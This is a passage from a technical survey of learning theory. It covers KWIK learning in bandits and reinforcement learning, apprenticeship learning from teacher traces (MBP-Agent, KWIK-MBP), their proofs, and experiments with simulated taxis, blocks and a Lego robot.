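*Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning* (Abernethy, Amin and colleagues, 2013) turned this contrast into a general result about bandit problems. For example, on each round a website sees a visitor and chooses an advertisement. The expected payoff is an unknown function of the features of both, and there may be too many visitors and advertisements to try every combination. The site's regret is how much less it expects to earn than if it chose the best advertisement for every visitor.

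Their algorithm combines two parts. One is a KWIK learner for the payoff function. The other is an optimizer that could find a nearly best advertisement for a single visitor if it were able to test several on that visitor. The site can show only one, so the algorithm sends the optimizer's tests to the KWIK learner instead:

1. The optimizer proposes an advertisement.
2. If the learner predicts its payoff, the optimizer takes the prediction as the result of the test and proposes another.
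3. If the learner outputs ⊥, the site shows that advertisement and gives the learner the observed payoff.
4. If the optimizer finishes without a ⊥, the site shows the advertisement it has chosen.

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a round that ends with ⊥ costs at most 1. Other rounds cost at most ε unless the learner's whole run fails, which has probability at most δ. The average regret over T rounds is therefore at most

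B(ε, δ)/T + ε + δ.

If a learner needs at most 1,000 labels for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the average regret over 100,000 rounds is at most 0.07.

In the main example, the payoff is a weighted sum of products, each multiplying one visitor feature by one advertisement feature. The payoff of an advertisement for expensive housecleaning might be higher if the visitor has an affluent postcode, but lower if the service isn't available in the visitor's city. With ten visitor features and ten advertisement features there are 100 products, so the problem becomes noisy linear regression with 100 weights.

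The average regret falls slowly. If the KWIK bound grows in proportion to 1/εᵖ, the average regret after T rounds is of order T^(−1/(p+1)), ignoring logarithms. Halving the average regret takes 8 times as many rounds when p = 2, as with coins, and 32 times as many when p = 4, as in Strehl and Littman's regression bound. Algorithms designed directly for linear bandits need only about 4 times as many.

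Abernethy and colleagues then asked whether the KWIK learner could be replaced by a weaker one that always predicts, sees every label and has an average error that shrinks to zero on any sequence of inputs. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is a class of payoff functions for which such a learner can predict efficiently and the optimizer works, but no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the average regret to zero. This holds even if the visitors arrive at random. PAC learning is weaker still, so it cannot replace KWIK learning here either. The result rules out a general method for turning these weaker learners into efficient bandit algorithms, but many bandit problems have efficient solutions that do not use KWIK learners.

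They also studied a setting in which new advertisements keep arriving, each with its own payoff function. KWIK learners still work if the number of advertisements grows more slowly than the number of visitors. If advertisements arrived as fast as visitors, the site could spend all its time learning about new ones.

### Predicting values instead of modelling the world

KWIK-Rmax learns how the world works and then plans. REKWIRE, a 2010 algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps, instead uses KWIK regression to learn the values of actions directly, so it needs no model of the next state and no separate planning. For each number of steps remaining, a learner predicts the total reward the agent can still earn after a given action. If an action's value is unknown, the agent treats it as highly valuable, which encourages exploration. Otherwise, the agent picks the action with the highest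 predicted value.

The difficulty is that the regression learners assume each label is the right answer plus random noise, and REKWIRE's labels can break this assumption. With one step left, the label is the reward. With more steps left, the agent adds the reward to the predicted value of the state it reaches, and that prediction comes from another learner, which may be slightly wrong or may output ⊥. REKWIRE is guaranteed to explore efficiently if the KWIK regression problem it creates can be solved efficiently, but it is not clear that this is possible in general. In small experiments, REKWIRE succeeded on tasks where popular exploration methods failed.

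### Robots and news stories

CORL, an algorithm for robot navigation, uses the KWIK approach to share experience between places. A robotic car moves differently on rocks and on carpet, but it moves in much the same way on every patch of carpet. CORL assumes that the car can tell which terrain it is on, and learns the average movement and the amount of random variation for each combination of terrain and action. With two terrains and three actions, there are only six combinations to learn, however many positions the car can occupy. CORL was tested on a real robotic car driving over different surfaces. Its planning was approximate, because no exact method exists for such problems in general, and its guarantee allows for the resulting error. In a related robot experiment, the agent used a noisy union to work out which features of its surroundings affected its movement.

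News recommendation is a bandit problem, in which the website chooses a story and the reader either clicks or doesn't. In the 2011 version of their KWIK paper, Li and colleagues credit the regression method of Walsh and colleagues as the motivation for LinUCB, an algorithm for choosing stories on Yahoo's front page. LinUCB predicts how likely a reader with features x is to click on a story, then adds a bonus proportional to

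√(xᵀQx),

where Q = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹ is the matrix from that method. It shows the story with the highest total. A story gets a larger bonus for a kind of reader who has rarely seen it. On a log of more than 33 million events, LinUCB got 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the readers' features.

Neither application directly tests the theorems. LinUCB never outputs ⊥, and its result concerns clicks in recorded data, not a limit on the number of wrong answers.

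### Better bounds and later theory

For finite MDPs, researchers have since found much lower limits than the one for KWIK-Rmax. The comparison below uses the same small world as before, with 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, and leaves out constants and logarithms:

| | Clearly suboptimal steps | In the small world |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK-Rmax with a table | S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 200,000,000 |
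| Mormax, a later modification of R-max | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | 20,000,000 |
| Minimum for any algorithm, in the worst case | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 20,000 |

A variant of another algorithm, UCRL, comes within logarithmic factors of the minimum if each action has only a few possible outcomes.

Part of the gap arises because R-max treats each state-action pair as either known or unknown. If a pair needs 185 trials, R-max ignores the first 184 results when it plans. Later algorithms use each result immediately and add a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate, much as LinUCB does. KWIK-Rmax also requires accurate probabilities for every event, although planning depends only on the average value of the next state. An error about which of two equally good states comes next does no harm, but the learner still uses labels to correct it.

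Most later theory measures regret instead of counting clearly suboptimal steps. A PAC-MDP agent with a fixed ε may stay slightly worse than the best policy forever, whereas an agent with low regret has to keep improving. For tasks that restart every H steps, the best algorithms for finite MDPs have total regret of order √(H³SAK) over K restarts, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

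To generalise across large worlds, this work usually replaces the KWIK learner with a set of plausible models. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020), the agent keeps every model that has predicted the values of the next states well enough so far. Before each restart, it picks the model in this set under which it could earn the most reward and follows the best policy for that model. If the model is wrong in a way that matters, the agent's experience will provide evidence against it. Unlike a KWIK learner, the agent never has to decide whether it knows an answer.

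When the true model is a weighted mixture of d known models, the limit on regret over T steps is of order d√(H³T), ignoring logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of states or actions. For other families of models, the limit depends on the eluder dimension. A large eluder dimension weakens the guarantee, but the agent can still act on its best guess, whereas a KWIK learner would have to keep asking.

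## How many demonstrations must a teacher give?

An agent alone at the control panel may have to try all 252 settings, because each failure rules out only one. A teacher who knows the right setting could show it. In *apprenticeship learning*, an agent learns from such demonstrations, and the main aim is to keep down the number it needs before it does about as well as its teacher.

### Demonstrations given in advance

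Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid exploration because they were working on an autonomous helicopter. Algorithms such as E³ steer an agent towards whatever it has not yet tried, which for a helicopter includes manoeuvres that end in a crash. Abbeel and Ng's first crash happened when a human pilot explored the helicopter's limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke the rotor head apart in mid-air.

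Their agent never explores on purpose. It works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task a number of times, and the agent records the states and actions.
2. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from all the data it has and computes a nearly optimal policy for those estimates.
3. It runs that policy several times in the real world.
4. If its average total reward is close enough to the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise it adds the data from the failed runs to its records and returns to step 2.

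The agent knows the reward function from the start, so it only has to learn the transitions. The theory covers finite worlds and worlds in which the next state is a linear function of the action and known features of the current state, plus noise.

The proof starts from the fact that the agent could have chosen the teacher's policy in step 2. The policy it does choose must therefore have an estimated value about as high as the teacher's, or higher. The demonstrations have made the model accurate wherever the teacher usually goes, so the model's estimate for the teacher's policy is roughly correct. If the agent's policy does clearly worse than the teacher's in reality, the model must have overestimated the agent's policy. By the simulation lemma, that policy must be reaching state-action pairs where the model is inaccurate, and the failed runs supply data about those pairs. This can happen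 only a polynomial number of times before the model has no serious errors left.

For a finite world with S states and A actions, the theorem asks for at least

4096 · S³AH⁵R³/α³

demonstrations, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. H is the number of steps in each demonstration, R is the largest reward and α is how far the agent may fall short of its teacher. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, R = 1 and α = 1, that comes to more than 800 billion. The theorem establishes that the number grows polynomially, but an engineer could not use it to decide how many flights to record.

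The teacher does not have to be an expert. Abbeel and Ng point out that the proof requires the first model to be accurate only for at least one good policy. A few good flights among many bad ones would be enough, and so would a set of bad flights that happened to pass through the right states.

*Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short commentary on the paper, questions the second step, in which the agent computes an approximate policy from an approximate model, and asks whether combining the two approximations into one would make learning faster or better. The theorem allows for both errors, but it does not show that separating them is best.

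### When the teacher's goal is unknown

A year earlier, the same two researchers had studied a different problem in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), where the agent knows how the world works but not what the teacher is trying to achieve. In their example, a good motorway driver balances speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and much else, but would find it hard to write down how much weight each one gets.

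The agent assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with unknown weights. It looks for a policy that produces the same average amount of each feature as the teacher's driving, with later steps counting for less. Two policies that match on every feature earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so the agent can equal the teacher without ever discovering the true weights. The number of demonstrations it needs is at most

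(2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ),

which is about 12,000 for k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

In the rest of this section, the agent sees its rewards. It does not have to work out the teacher's goal, and it may end up doing better than the teacher.

### Demonstrations given after a failure

Walsh and colleagues, in the 2010 paper that also describes the conjunction learner, changed the protocol so that the teacher does not have to provide every demonstration before learning begins. Each episode goes like this:

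1. The world puts the agent in a start state s₀.
2. The agent acts until the episode ends or reaches a limit of H steps.
3. If the teacher believes it has a better policy for that episode, it provides a *trace*. It starts again from s₀ and follows its own policy, while the agent observes every state, action and reward.

The protocol doesn't specify how the teacher decides when to provide a trace. In Walsh and colleagues' experiments, the teacher estimated the reward it would get if it took over after each of the agent's actions. It provided a trace if any action looked more than ε worse than the teacher's own choice in the same state.

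This test can be unfair to an agent that has found something the teacher doesn't know about. Suppose the agent turns into a tunnel that is a short cut, but the teacher's policy is to turn round whenever it finds itself in the tunnel. The teacher will count the turn as a waste of time, although the agent is about to arrive early. A limit on the number of traces should not penalise the agent for such cases, so Walsh and colleagues count only valid traces. A trace is *valid* if

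V_T − ε > V_A,

where V_T and V_A are the true values, from s₀, of the teacher's policy and of the policy the agent has just followed. These are expected rewards, so bad luck in a single episode does not make a trace valid.

An agent is *PAC-MDP-Trace* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of valid traces it receives over its lifetime is at most polynomial in the size of the world's description, the number of actions, the largest reward and 1/(1 − γ). The bounds for particular classes also depend on ε and δ.

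Taken literally, this definition lets any agent stay within the limit if its teacher never provides a trace. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, describe the same measure as the number of episodes in which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the teacher's. The two counts agree if the teacher provides a trace after every such episode, as the proof below assumes.

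A trace begins at s₀, not where the agent went wrong. If the agent took a wrong turn at the first junction and got lost in a side street, the trace may never enter that street. The proof has to show that the agent will still learn something from the trace.

### Learners that guess

The agent in this protocol needs a learner for its model of the world. KWIK learners would work, but they request too many labels when learning long conjunctions. Mistake-bound learners can handle conjunctions, but their theory does not cover noisy labels. Walsh and colleagues therefore define a *mistake-bounded predictor* (MBP), which is allowed to make mistakes, as in the mistake-bound model, and to learn from noisy labels, as in KWIK. An MBP predicts a label for every input and then sees a label. A prediction counts as a mistake if it differs from the true expected label by more than ε. With probability at least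 1 − δ, the total number of mistakes must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the hypothesis class.

With noisy labels, the learner can't always tell when it has made a mistake. The definition counts errors that only someone who knew the true function could see.

Every class that is KWIK-learnable or mistake-bound learnable is also MBP-learnable:

- **From KWIK.** As in the conversion to a mistake-bound learner, the MBP runs a KWIK learner and guesses whenever it outputs ⊥. It gives the KWIK learner a label only after a ⊥, as that learner's guarantee requires. Apart from a failed run, only the guesses can be mistakes, so their number is at most the KWIK bound.
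- **From mistake-bound learning.** This model has no noise, and without noise the two definitions ask for the same thing. A mistake-bound learner needs no changes.

For the coin with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first conversion gives an MBP that makes at most 185 mistakes.

The two kinds of learner can also work together. Suppose an agent's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 when a certain conjunction of ten variables is true, and −1 otherwise. One learner predicts whether the conjunction is true, and another estimates the average of the random reward. The reward is negative exactly when the conjunction is false, so each label can be sent to the right learner. The conjunction learner makes at most 10 mistakes and the other at most 185, so together they make at most 195.

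Walsh and colleagues call this arrangement an *MB-partition*. It requires the agent to be able to distinguish the two kinds of outcome. If the random reward could also be −1, the agent could not determine whether a reward of −1 was evidence about the conjunction or the average. The input partition, cross product and union rules for KWIK learners also have MBP versions.

### Explore, exploit or explain

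The main theorem is that an agent is PAC-MDP-Trace whenever the transitions and rewards of its world are MBP-learnable. The agent in the theorem, MBP-Agent, treats its learners' predictions as facts, computes the best policy for the resulting model and follows it. After every step, it gives the learners the observed result as a label, and it does the same with every step of a trace. It is not optimistic about unfamiliar actions and cannot mark them as unfamiliar.

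The proof divides state-action pairs into *known* pairs, for which the learners' current predictions are accurate, and *unknown* pairs, for which they are not. This division exists only in the proof, because the agent can't tell the two apart.

As before, let V_T and V_A be the true values of the teacher's and the agent's policies from s₀, and let U_T and U_A be the values of those policies in the agent's model. The designer makes the learners accurate enough that errors on known pairs always change a policy's value by less than ε/2. So if the model's value for a policy is off by more than ε/2, the simulation lemma implies that running the policy in the real world has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown pair.

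Every episode falls into one of three cases:

- **Explore.** U_A and V_A differ by more than ε/2. The model is wrong about the agent's own policy, so by following that policy the agent has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown pair and getting a label for it.
- **Exploit.** U_A and V_A are within ε/2 of each other, and V_A ≥ V_T − ε. The agent is doing about as well as the teacher, or better, and any trace it receives is not valid.
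- **Explain.** U_A and V_A are within ε/2 of each other, but V_A < V_T − ε. The model is right about the agent's policy, which is nevertheless clearly worse than the teacher's.

In the explain case, the agent's own experience may teach it nothing, because everything happens much as its model predicts. It needs the trace, and the following inequalities show why the trace helps:

U_T ≤ U_A ≤ V_A + ε/2 < (V_T − ε) + ε/2 = V_T − ε/2.

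The first step holds because the agent chose the best policy for its model, so the teacher's policy can't have a higher value in that model. The second holds because U_A and V_A are within ε/2 of each other, and the third because V_A < V_T − ε. Together they give U_T < V_T − ε/2, so the teacher's policy has a value in the model that is too low by more than ε/2. The teacher's route must therefore have a reasonable chance of passing through an unknown pair, even if it never goes near the place where the agent got lost.

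Suppose ε = 1, the teacher's policy is worth 8, and the agent's policy is worth 5 but has a value of 5.3 in the model. The teacher's policy can't have a value above 5.3 in the model, or the agent would have chosen it instead. The model therefore undervalues the teacher's policy by at least 2.7, and the trace can show where the model is wrong.

Each time the agent or the teacher reaches an unknown pair, the learners make a mistake, and they can make only B mistakes in total. This limits the number of explore and explain episodes, which are the only episodes where valid traces occur.

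Walsh and colleagues sketch a proof in which these episodes reach an unknown pair "with high probability". The simulation lemma supports a weaker claim, that the chance is at least about ε/V_max, as in the proof for KWIK-Rmax. The theorem still holds, but the limit on valid traces becomes about B × V_max/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. With V_max = 10 and ε = 1, that is ten traces for each mistake. If the world and both policies are deterministic, the route always passes through an unknown pair, so B traces are enough.

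The same inequalities explain why the 2005 algorithm needs no further demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng collect so many at the start that the model's value for the teacher's policy is correct from then on. That rules out the explain case, and the agent can learn the rest from its own failures. In the later protocol, the teacher provides traces only as they are needed, but the agent just stops receiving valid traces and never finds out whether it has caught up.

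The theorem covers finite tables and linear worlds, since both are KWIK-learnable, but an agent could learn those worlds efficiently without a teacher. The theorem is more interesting for worlds with long conjunctions.

### The combination lock

A lock has n tumblers, each set to 0 or 1, and opens only when certain tumblers are in the right positions. An agent working alone may have to try up to 2ⁿ settings, which is more than a billion for 30 tumblers. As in the control panel example, a KWIK learner would have to ask about every new setting, while a mistake-bound learner's pessimistic predictions might keep the agent from trying any.

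With a teacher, this pessimism does no harm. The agent fails to open the lock, and the teacher opens it from the same start. The conjunction learner's list starts with two conditions for each tumbler ("tumbler 1 is at 0" and "tumbler 1 is at 1"). The teacher's success leaves only the n conditions that match the teacher's setting. If every tumbler matters, the learner has the exact rule after a single trace.

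If some tumblers don't matter, the learner's rule is stricter than the real one. An agent that can set all the tumblers freely can still copy the teacher's setting, so it needs no more help. But suppose tumbler 7 is irrelevant, was at 1 in the first trace, and is jammed at 0 in a later episode. According to the learner's rule, the lock can't be opened, so the agent doesn't try. The teacher then opens it, and the learner removes "tumbler 7 is at 1" from its rule.

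Each further trace of this kind removes at least one irrelevant condition. With 10 tumblers, 4 of them irrelevant, the agent needs at most 1 + 4 = 5 traces. With n tumblers, at least one of which matters, it never needs more than n traces.

### Counterexamples

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) had already shown how much a learner gains from a teacher who does more than say yes or no. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher may give a *counterexample*, an input for which the proposed rule and the true one give different answers. In a *membership query*, the learner picks a single input and asks for its label, as an agent does when it tests a single setting of the lock.

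Suppose the true rule is a conjunction that fixes all n variables, so that only one setting makes it true. Angluin proves that a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries if the teacher answers its equivalence queries with only "yes" or "no". Membership queries do not reduce that number. If the teacher also gives counterexamples, Angluin's method needs at most 2n + 1 equivalence queries for any conjunction of n variables. For n = 10, that is 21 queries instead of 1,023.

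The learner in her method always proposes the strictest rule that fits its data, so every counterexample is an input for which the true rule gives "true". For the lock, each counterexample is a setting that opens it. Littlestone showed that an algorithm designed for equivalence queries can often be converted to one for learning from prediction mistakes, and vice versa.

A trace works much like a counterexample. When the agent acts on its model, it in effect proposes that no better policy exists, and the teacher disproves this by carrying one out. Giving traces is also easier than answering equivalence queries, because the teacher only needs to judge whether it could have done better in the last episode. Angluin concedes that a human expert may be unable to judge correctly whether a whole rule is right, as an equivalence query requires, and suggests testing the rule on random examples instead.

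### Planning rules with chance effects

Walsh and colleagues applied their theorem to *stochastic STRIPS*, a notation for planning problems in which actions can have random results. It describes a state as a list of facts, such as "block b is on block c". Each action has a *precondition* (a conjunction of facts) and a set of possible effects. Each effect adds some facts and deletes others.

For example, a robot can put down a block only if it is holding that block and the target is another block with nothing on top. With probability 0.8, the block ends up on the target and the robot's hand is empty. With probability 0.2, nothing changes.

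The agent knows the possible effects of each action but not their probabilities or the preconditions. It learns both with an MB-partition, in which a conjunction learner learns each precondition and the KWIK regression method described earlier estimates the probabilities, even when several effects could explain the same change.

The partition works only if the agent receives a distinct failure signal whenever a precondition is false. Without that signal, the agent could not tell whether an action was impossible or had failed by chance, since the block stays in the robot's hand in both cases.

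The conjunction learners start with preconditions that are much too strict. If the teacher's first demonstration places a block on a red block, the agent will assume that the lower block must be red until another trace shows a different colour. If the preconditions are so strict that no plan can reach the goal, the agent acts at random until the episode ends, which prompts the teacher to give a trace. Each such trace removes at least one fact from some precondition, so with A actions and n facts that might matter to each, learning the preconditions takes at most A × n traces.

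These rules refer to blocks in general, so once the agent has seen the teacher put one block on another, it can use what it learned for every other pair.

### When the agent can't see which effect occurred

*Object-oriented MDPs* describe a world as a set of objects with attributes, such as a position. An action can have several effects, and each one occurs under its own condition. In an example from the same paper, a character tries to walk right along a track that ends at position 5:

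| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| The way is clear and the footing is good | It moves two places, but not past 5 |
| The way is clear, but the floor is wet and freezing | It moves one place, but not past 5 |
| There is a wall | It stays where it is |

If the character starts at 4 and ends at 5, it may have moved one place, or tried to move two and stopped at the limit. The agent doesn't know which condition was true, so it doesn't know which conjunction learner should receive the example.

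Because the character moved, the agent can still rule out the third effect. Walsh and colleagues therefore have the agent learn when each effect does *not* occur. Since one of the three conditions must be true, the third effect fails to occur exactly when the first or second condition is true. This rule has the form "(a and b) or (c and d)", which a mistake-bound learner can handle. The agent can now learn from the ambiguous step, which is a definite example of the third effect not occurring.

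The conditions can be any length, but the number of effects must be small and fixed. The agent must also know the possible effects in advance, and the world must be deterministic. Earlier KWIK methods for such worlds allowed only short conditions. Walsh and colleagues leave open whether their approach can be extended to effects that occur by chance.

### A simulated taxi and a table of blocks

The first of their three experiments used a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid with walls. The taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver him to one of four destinations. The agent had to learn how movement worked and when it could pick up and drop off a passenger. MBP-Agent, which received a trace whenever its policy was worse than the teacher's, reached optimal behaviour in fewer episodes than DOORmax, a KWIK-based agent that explored alone. MBP-Agent received 4 to 7 traces in each trial.

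To make the comparison possible, Walsh and colleagues gave both agents conjunction learners and designed the effects so that the agents could always tell which effect had occurred. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a teacher, but doesn't test the method for handling ambiguous effects.

The second experiment used a simulated table with three blocks and the random "put down" action described above. The agent could also use extra versions of "pick up" and "put down" that did nothing 80 percent of the time. Walsh and colleagues compared four agents over 30 episodes and averaged the results of 30 trials:

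| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| MBP-Agent with an optimal teacher | Learned the preconditions, and to avoid the unreliable actions, from one trace |
| MBP-Agent with a teacher who used the unreliable actions half the time | Learned the preconditions quickly and eventually acted optimally |
| KWIK agent that knew the preconditions | Improved at about the same rate as the agent with the poor teacher |
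| KWIK agent that had to learn everything | Needed far more exploration to carry out the actions correctly |

With four blocks, the optimal teacher had to give two traces. Because the second agent learned a model instead of copying its teacher, it planned better than the teacher did. The teacher often chose the wrong action, but the agent still learned from the traces how reliable each action was.

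### A taxi made of Lego

In the third experiment, a person taught a small robot to do the taxi task in the real world. *Efficient Apprenticeship Learning with Smart Humans* (Subramanian and Littman, 2010) describes the set-up. The robot was built from a Lego Mindstorms kit and drove around a flat platform about a metre wide, while an overhead camera tracked its position. Its passenger was a Rubik's Cube, which it held against its body with a gripper. The robot received a reward of −1 for every step and 0 for dropping the cube in the right place, so the best policy was the fastest. The teacher gave a trace by driving the robot from a laptop.

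The robot assumed that its action would change nothing in a condition it had not seen before, so it relied on the teacher to show that such actions worked.

The robot's motors and sensors were imprecise, so the same action did not always have the same result. Walsh and colleagues told the robot which conditions it might meet and left it to learn the effects of its actions and their probabilities. They stopped giving traces once it had completed the task twice on its own from random starting positions.

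| Version | Conditions | Traces | Learning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knew how walls affected its movement | 6 | 5 | 159 |
| The robot had to learn about walls too | 60 | 10 | 516 |

With ten times as many conditions, the robot needed only twice as many traces and just over three times as many steps. This is encouraging, but it compares only two settings. Since the robot knew the conditions in advance, the experiment also didn't test learning long conjunctions, the problem for which a teacher helps most in theory.

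Subramanian and Littman report that the robot learned the task from one demonstration. They do not say how many conditions it had to handle, and they mention learning the conditions from a given set of effects, the reverse of the arrangement above. The two results may therefore come from different versions of the task.

### What the agent has to know beforehand

The small numbers of traces in these experiments depend partly on what the designers had already supplied:

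| Setting | What the agent is given | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| The 2005 algorithm | States, actions and rewards | Transition probabilities |
| Stochastic STRIPS | The facts that can describe a state, and the possible effects of each action | Preconditions and the probabilities of effects |
| Object-oriented MDPs | The facts that can appear in conditions, and the possible effects of each action | The condition for each effect |
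| The Lego robot | The conditions it might meet | Effects and their probabilities |

MBP-Agent also needs a planner that can find the best policy for its model. The teacher must be able to return to the start state of the last episode. Returning is easy in a simulation or on a tabletop, but much harder if the agent has broken something.

Finally, the agent must see the rewards in each trace as well as the states and actions. It uses the rewards to learn which outcomes are worth reaching, which lets it outperform a poor teacher. Without them, it would have to infer the teacher's goal, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or copy the teacher's actions, including the bad ones.

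## Can the student explore alone and call the teacher only when needed?

MBP-Agent, the apprentice that treats its model's predictions as facts, never explores on purpose. In an ordinary finite world, it finds the best policy for the part the teacher has shown it and stays in that part, so the teacher has to demonstrate the rest. The number of traces grows in proportion to S × A, the number of state-action pairs, even though an R-max agent could learn the same world without a teacher.

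As a remedy, Walsh and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the student explore alone to learn whatever it can learn efficiently that way, and that the teacher give traces only for the rest, such as long conjunctions.

### Counting only the teacher's time

PAC-MDP-Trace counts the episodes in which the student does clearly worse than its teacher. A student that explores alone will have many such episodes, so this count is a poor measure of how much help the student needs. Walsh and colleagues instead use a *teacher interaction bound*. This is the number of traces a teacher must give so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student takes only polynomially many steps in episodes where it does clearly worse than the teacher, both between consecutive traces and after the last one.

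The measure reflects a judgement that a demonstration is far more burdensome than a step of exploration. The designer tries to minimize the number of traces, but only has to keep the number of bad steps within a polynomial limit. For a finite table, the bound on traces is zero because KWIK-Rmax meets this requirement without a teacher. The bound is never higher than the PAC-MDP-Trace bound for the same student.

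### A student that explores some things and guesses others

The student's model comes from *KWIK-MBP* learners, which may each output ⊥ at most K times and make at most M mistakes, where K and M are both polynomial. KWIK-MBP extends the learning model of Sayedi and colleagues to noisy labels.

When a learner outputs ⊥, the student assumes the best possible outcome, as R-max does, so it has a reason to try the action. The student accepts any prediction a learner makes, even a default guess.

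The designer can therefore decide what the student explores by choosing its learners. A coin learner outputs ⊥ ("I don't know") until it has seen enough tosses, so the student collects them itself. A conjunction learner predicts that any untried setting of the combination lock will fail, so the student leaves the lock to the teacher.

Each episode goes like this:

1. The student computes the best policy for its model and announces U_A, the total reward it expects from the start state.
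2. The teacher compares U_A with V_T, the true value of its own policy. If U_A < V_T − ε/2, it gives a trace from the same start state.
3. The student updates its model if it received a trace, then acts and learns from the results.

### Why the student has to announce its expectations

A teacher who judged the student only by its results would often interrupt when it didn't need help. Suppose a machine has ten switches, and its power supply allows two to be on at once. The machine starts if switch 2 or switch 5 is on, but the student doesn't know this. The student's disjunction learner predicts that the machine will start whenever two undecided switches are on, and learns only when that prediction is wrong.

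The student turns on switches 1 and 3, finds that the machine doesn't start, and rules out both. If the teacher responds by turning on 2 and 5, the machine starts, as the student's model had predicted. A person would copy the teacher, but this student learns nothing from an example it predicted correctly.

If the student announces U_A, the teacher can tell when the student wrongly expects to do well and let it discover the mistake by exploring. A student with a pessimistic model announces a low value, which prompts the teacher to step in. The student could instead announce its chance of reaching a goal or reveal its whole model, but U_A is a single number that is easy to communicate and works for any MDP.

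### Which mistakes cost traces

Walsh and colleagues call a mistake *pessimistic* if it makes the model undervalue some policy by more than ε/2. The conjunction learner's wrong "false" can do this by making a good plan look impossible. The disjunction learner's wrong "true" doesn't, and neither does a don't-know reply (⊥), because the student replaces it with the highest possible reward. If the learners make P pessimistic mistakes, the bound on teacher interactions is polynomial in P, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The student spends time on don't-know replies and optimistic mistakes without needing the teacher's help.

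The proof extends the explore-exploit-explain argument. Suppose the teacher's policy has value 8 and ε = 1, so the teacher gives a trace if the student announces a value below 7.5. The student's policy is good enough if its true value, V_A, is at least 7.

| Case | Announced value, U_A | True value, V_A | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 5.3 | 5 | The teacher gives a trace |
| Exploit | 7.8 | 7.6 | No trace, and the student is good enough |
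| Exploit | 7.2 | 7.4 | The teacher gives a trace, although the student is good enough |
| Explore | 9.5 | 5 | No trace, and the student can discover its own error |
| Explore | 7.6 | 9 | No trace, and the student does better than the teacher |
| Explore | 6 | 9 | The teacher gives a trace, although the student does better |

The teacher knows U_A but not V_A, so it sometimes helps a student who is already good enough. These traces are still informative for the same reason as in the explain case. The model's value for the teacher's policy can't be above U_A, so that value is more than 0.5 too low.

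If the student announces 7.5 or more, either its policy is worth at least 7 or the model overvalues that policy by more than 0.5. In the second case, the student can discover the error by carrying out its plan.

The designer can also choose a number k greater than 2, make the model accurate to ε/k, and have the teacher step in only when U_A falls below V_T − (k − 1)ε/k. With k = 4, the threshold in the example drops to 7.25. Fewer students who are already good enough then receive traces, but the learners need more data to reach the stricter accuracy. So a larger k may raise or lower the number of traces, depending on the problem.

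### Blocks and berries

Walsh and colleagues tested the method on the simulated table of blocks from the earlier apprenticeship experiments. The actions had preconditions of three or four facts, and the teacher used the unreliable actions half the time. They compared three students over 30 trials:

- **The KWIK student** always expected a high reward, so it never received a trace. It spent its time testing possible preconditions, of which there are exponentially many.
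- **The MBP student** learned the preconditions from its first trace but went on receiving traces for several more episodes. It used these to learn how reliable each action was, which it could have discovered alone.
- **The KWIK-MBP student** also learned the preconditions from one trace, then explored the probabilities without help. It learned them faster than the MBP student because it tried the actions it knew least about, while the teacher's traces often repeated what the MBP student had already seen.

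In two of the 30 trials, the teacher gave the KWIK-MBP student another trace, once at episode 5 and once at episode 19. A run of bad luck can make a student underestimate how much reward it can earn, and the teacher then provides another trace.

In the second experiment, the student moved along a chain of five locations where a monster called the wumpus wandered at random. The student lost 5 points while the wumpus was alive and gained 2 for picking a berry. The chance of killing it with an arrow depended on exactly where the student and the wumpus stood. The teacher was an expert hunter who ignored the berries.

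The KWIK student explored with little success. The MBP student soon learned from the teacher's traces how to hunt, but rarely learned to pick berries. The KWIK-MBP student started by exploring the rewards and found the berries. It then expected to earn only what the berries were worth, which was low enough for the teacher to step in. The teacher began giving traces at episode 2 and gave steadily fewer until episode 10. By then the student was killing the wumpus and picking berries, and earning more than the MBP student.

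In this experiment, the designers decided what the student should leave to the teacher. The effects of the student's actions were KWIK-learnable in theory, since each depended on only a few variables. But a single action had 50 combinations to try: five positions for the student, five for the wumpus and two conditions (alive or dead). Walsh and colleagues judged that trying them all would take too long, so they used a learner that predicted no change when it had little data. That prediction was usually pessimistic, which led the student to call the teacher.

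### A teacher who can only watch

If the student can't announce U_A, the teacher can estimate the student's ability by watching it run m episodes from a fixed start state before deciding whether to give a trace. m must be large enough for the student to explore everything it can learn efficiently at its current stage, and then for the teacher to estimate the value of the student's policy. Walsh and colleagues call what the student can explore at that stage the *zone of tractable exploration*.

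Both requirements are polynomial, but the wait can be long. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The theory requires k to be at least 4, so the teacher must estimate the average to within 0.25. That estimate alone takes about 3,000 episodes before each decision, by Hoeffding's inequality.

### Choosing the best examples

In all these schemes, a trace shows the teacher doing the task as it normally would. A teacher who deliberately chose informative examples might need fewer of them. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied how few examples are enough when the teacher picks the inputs.

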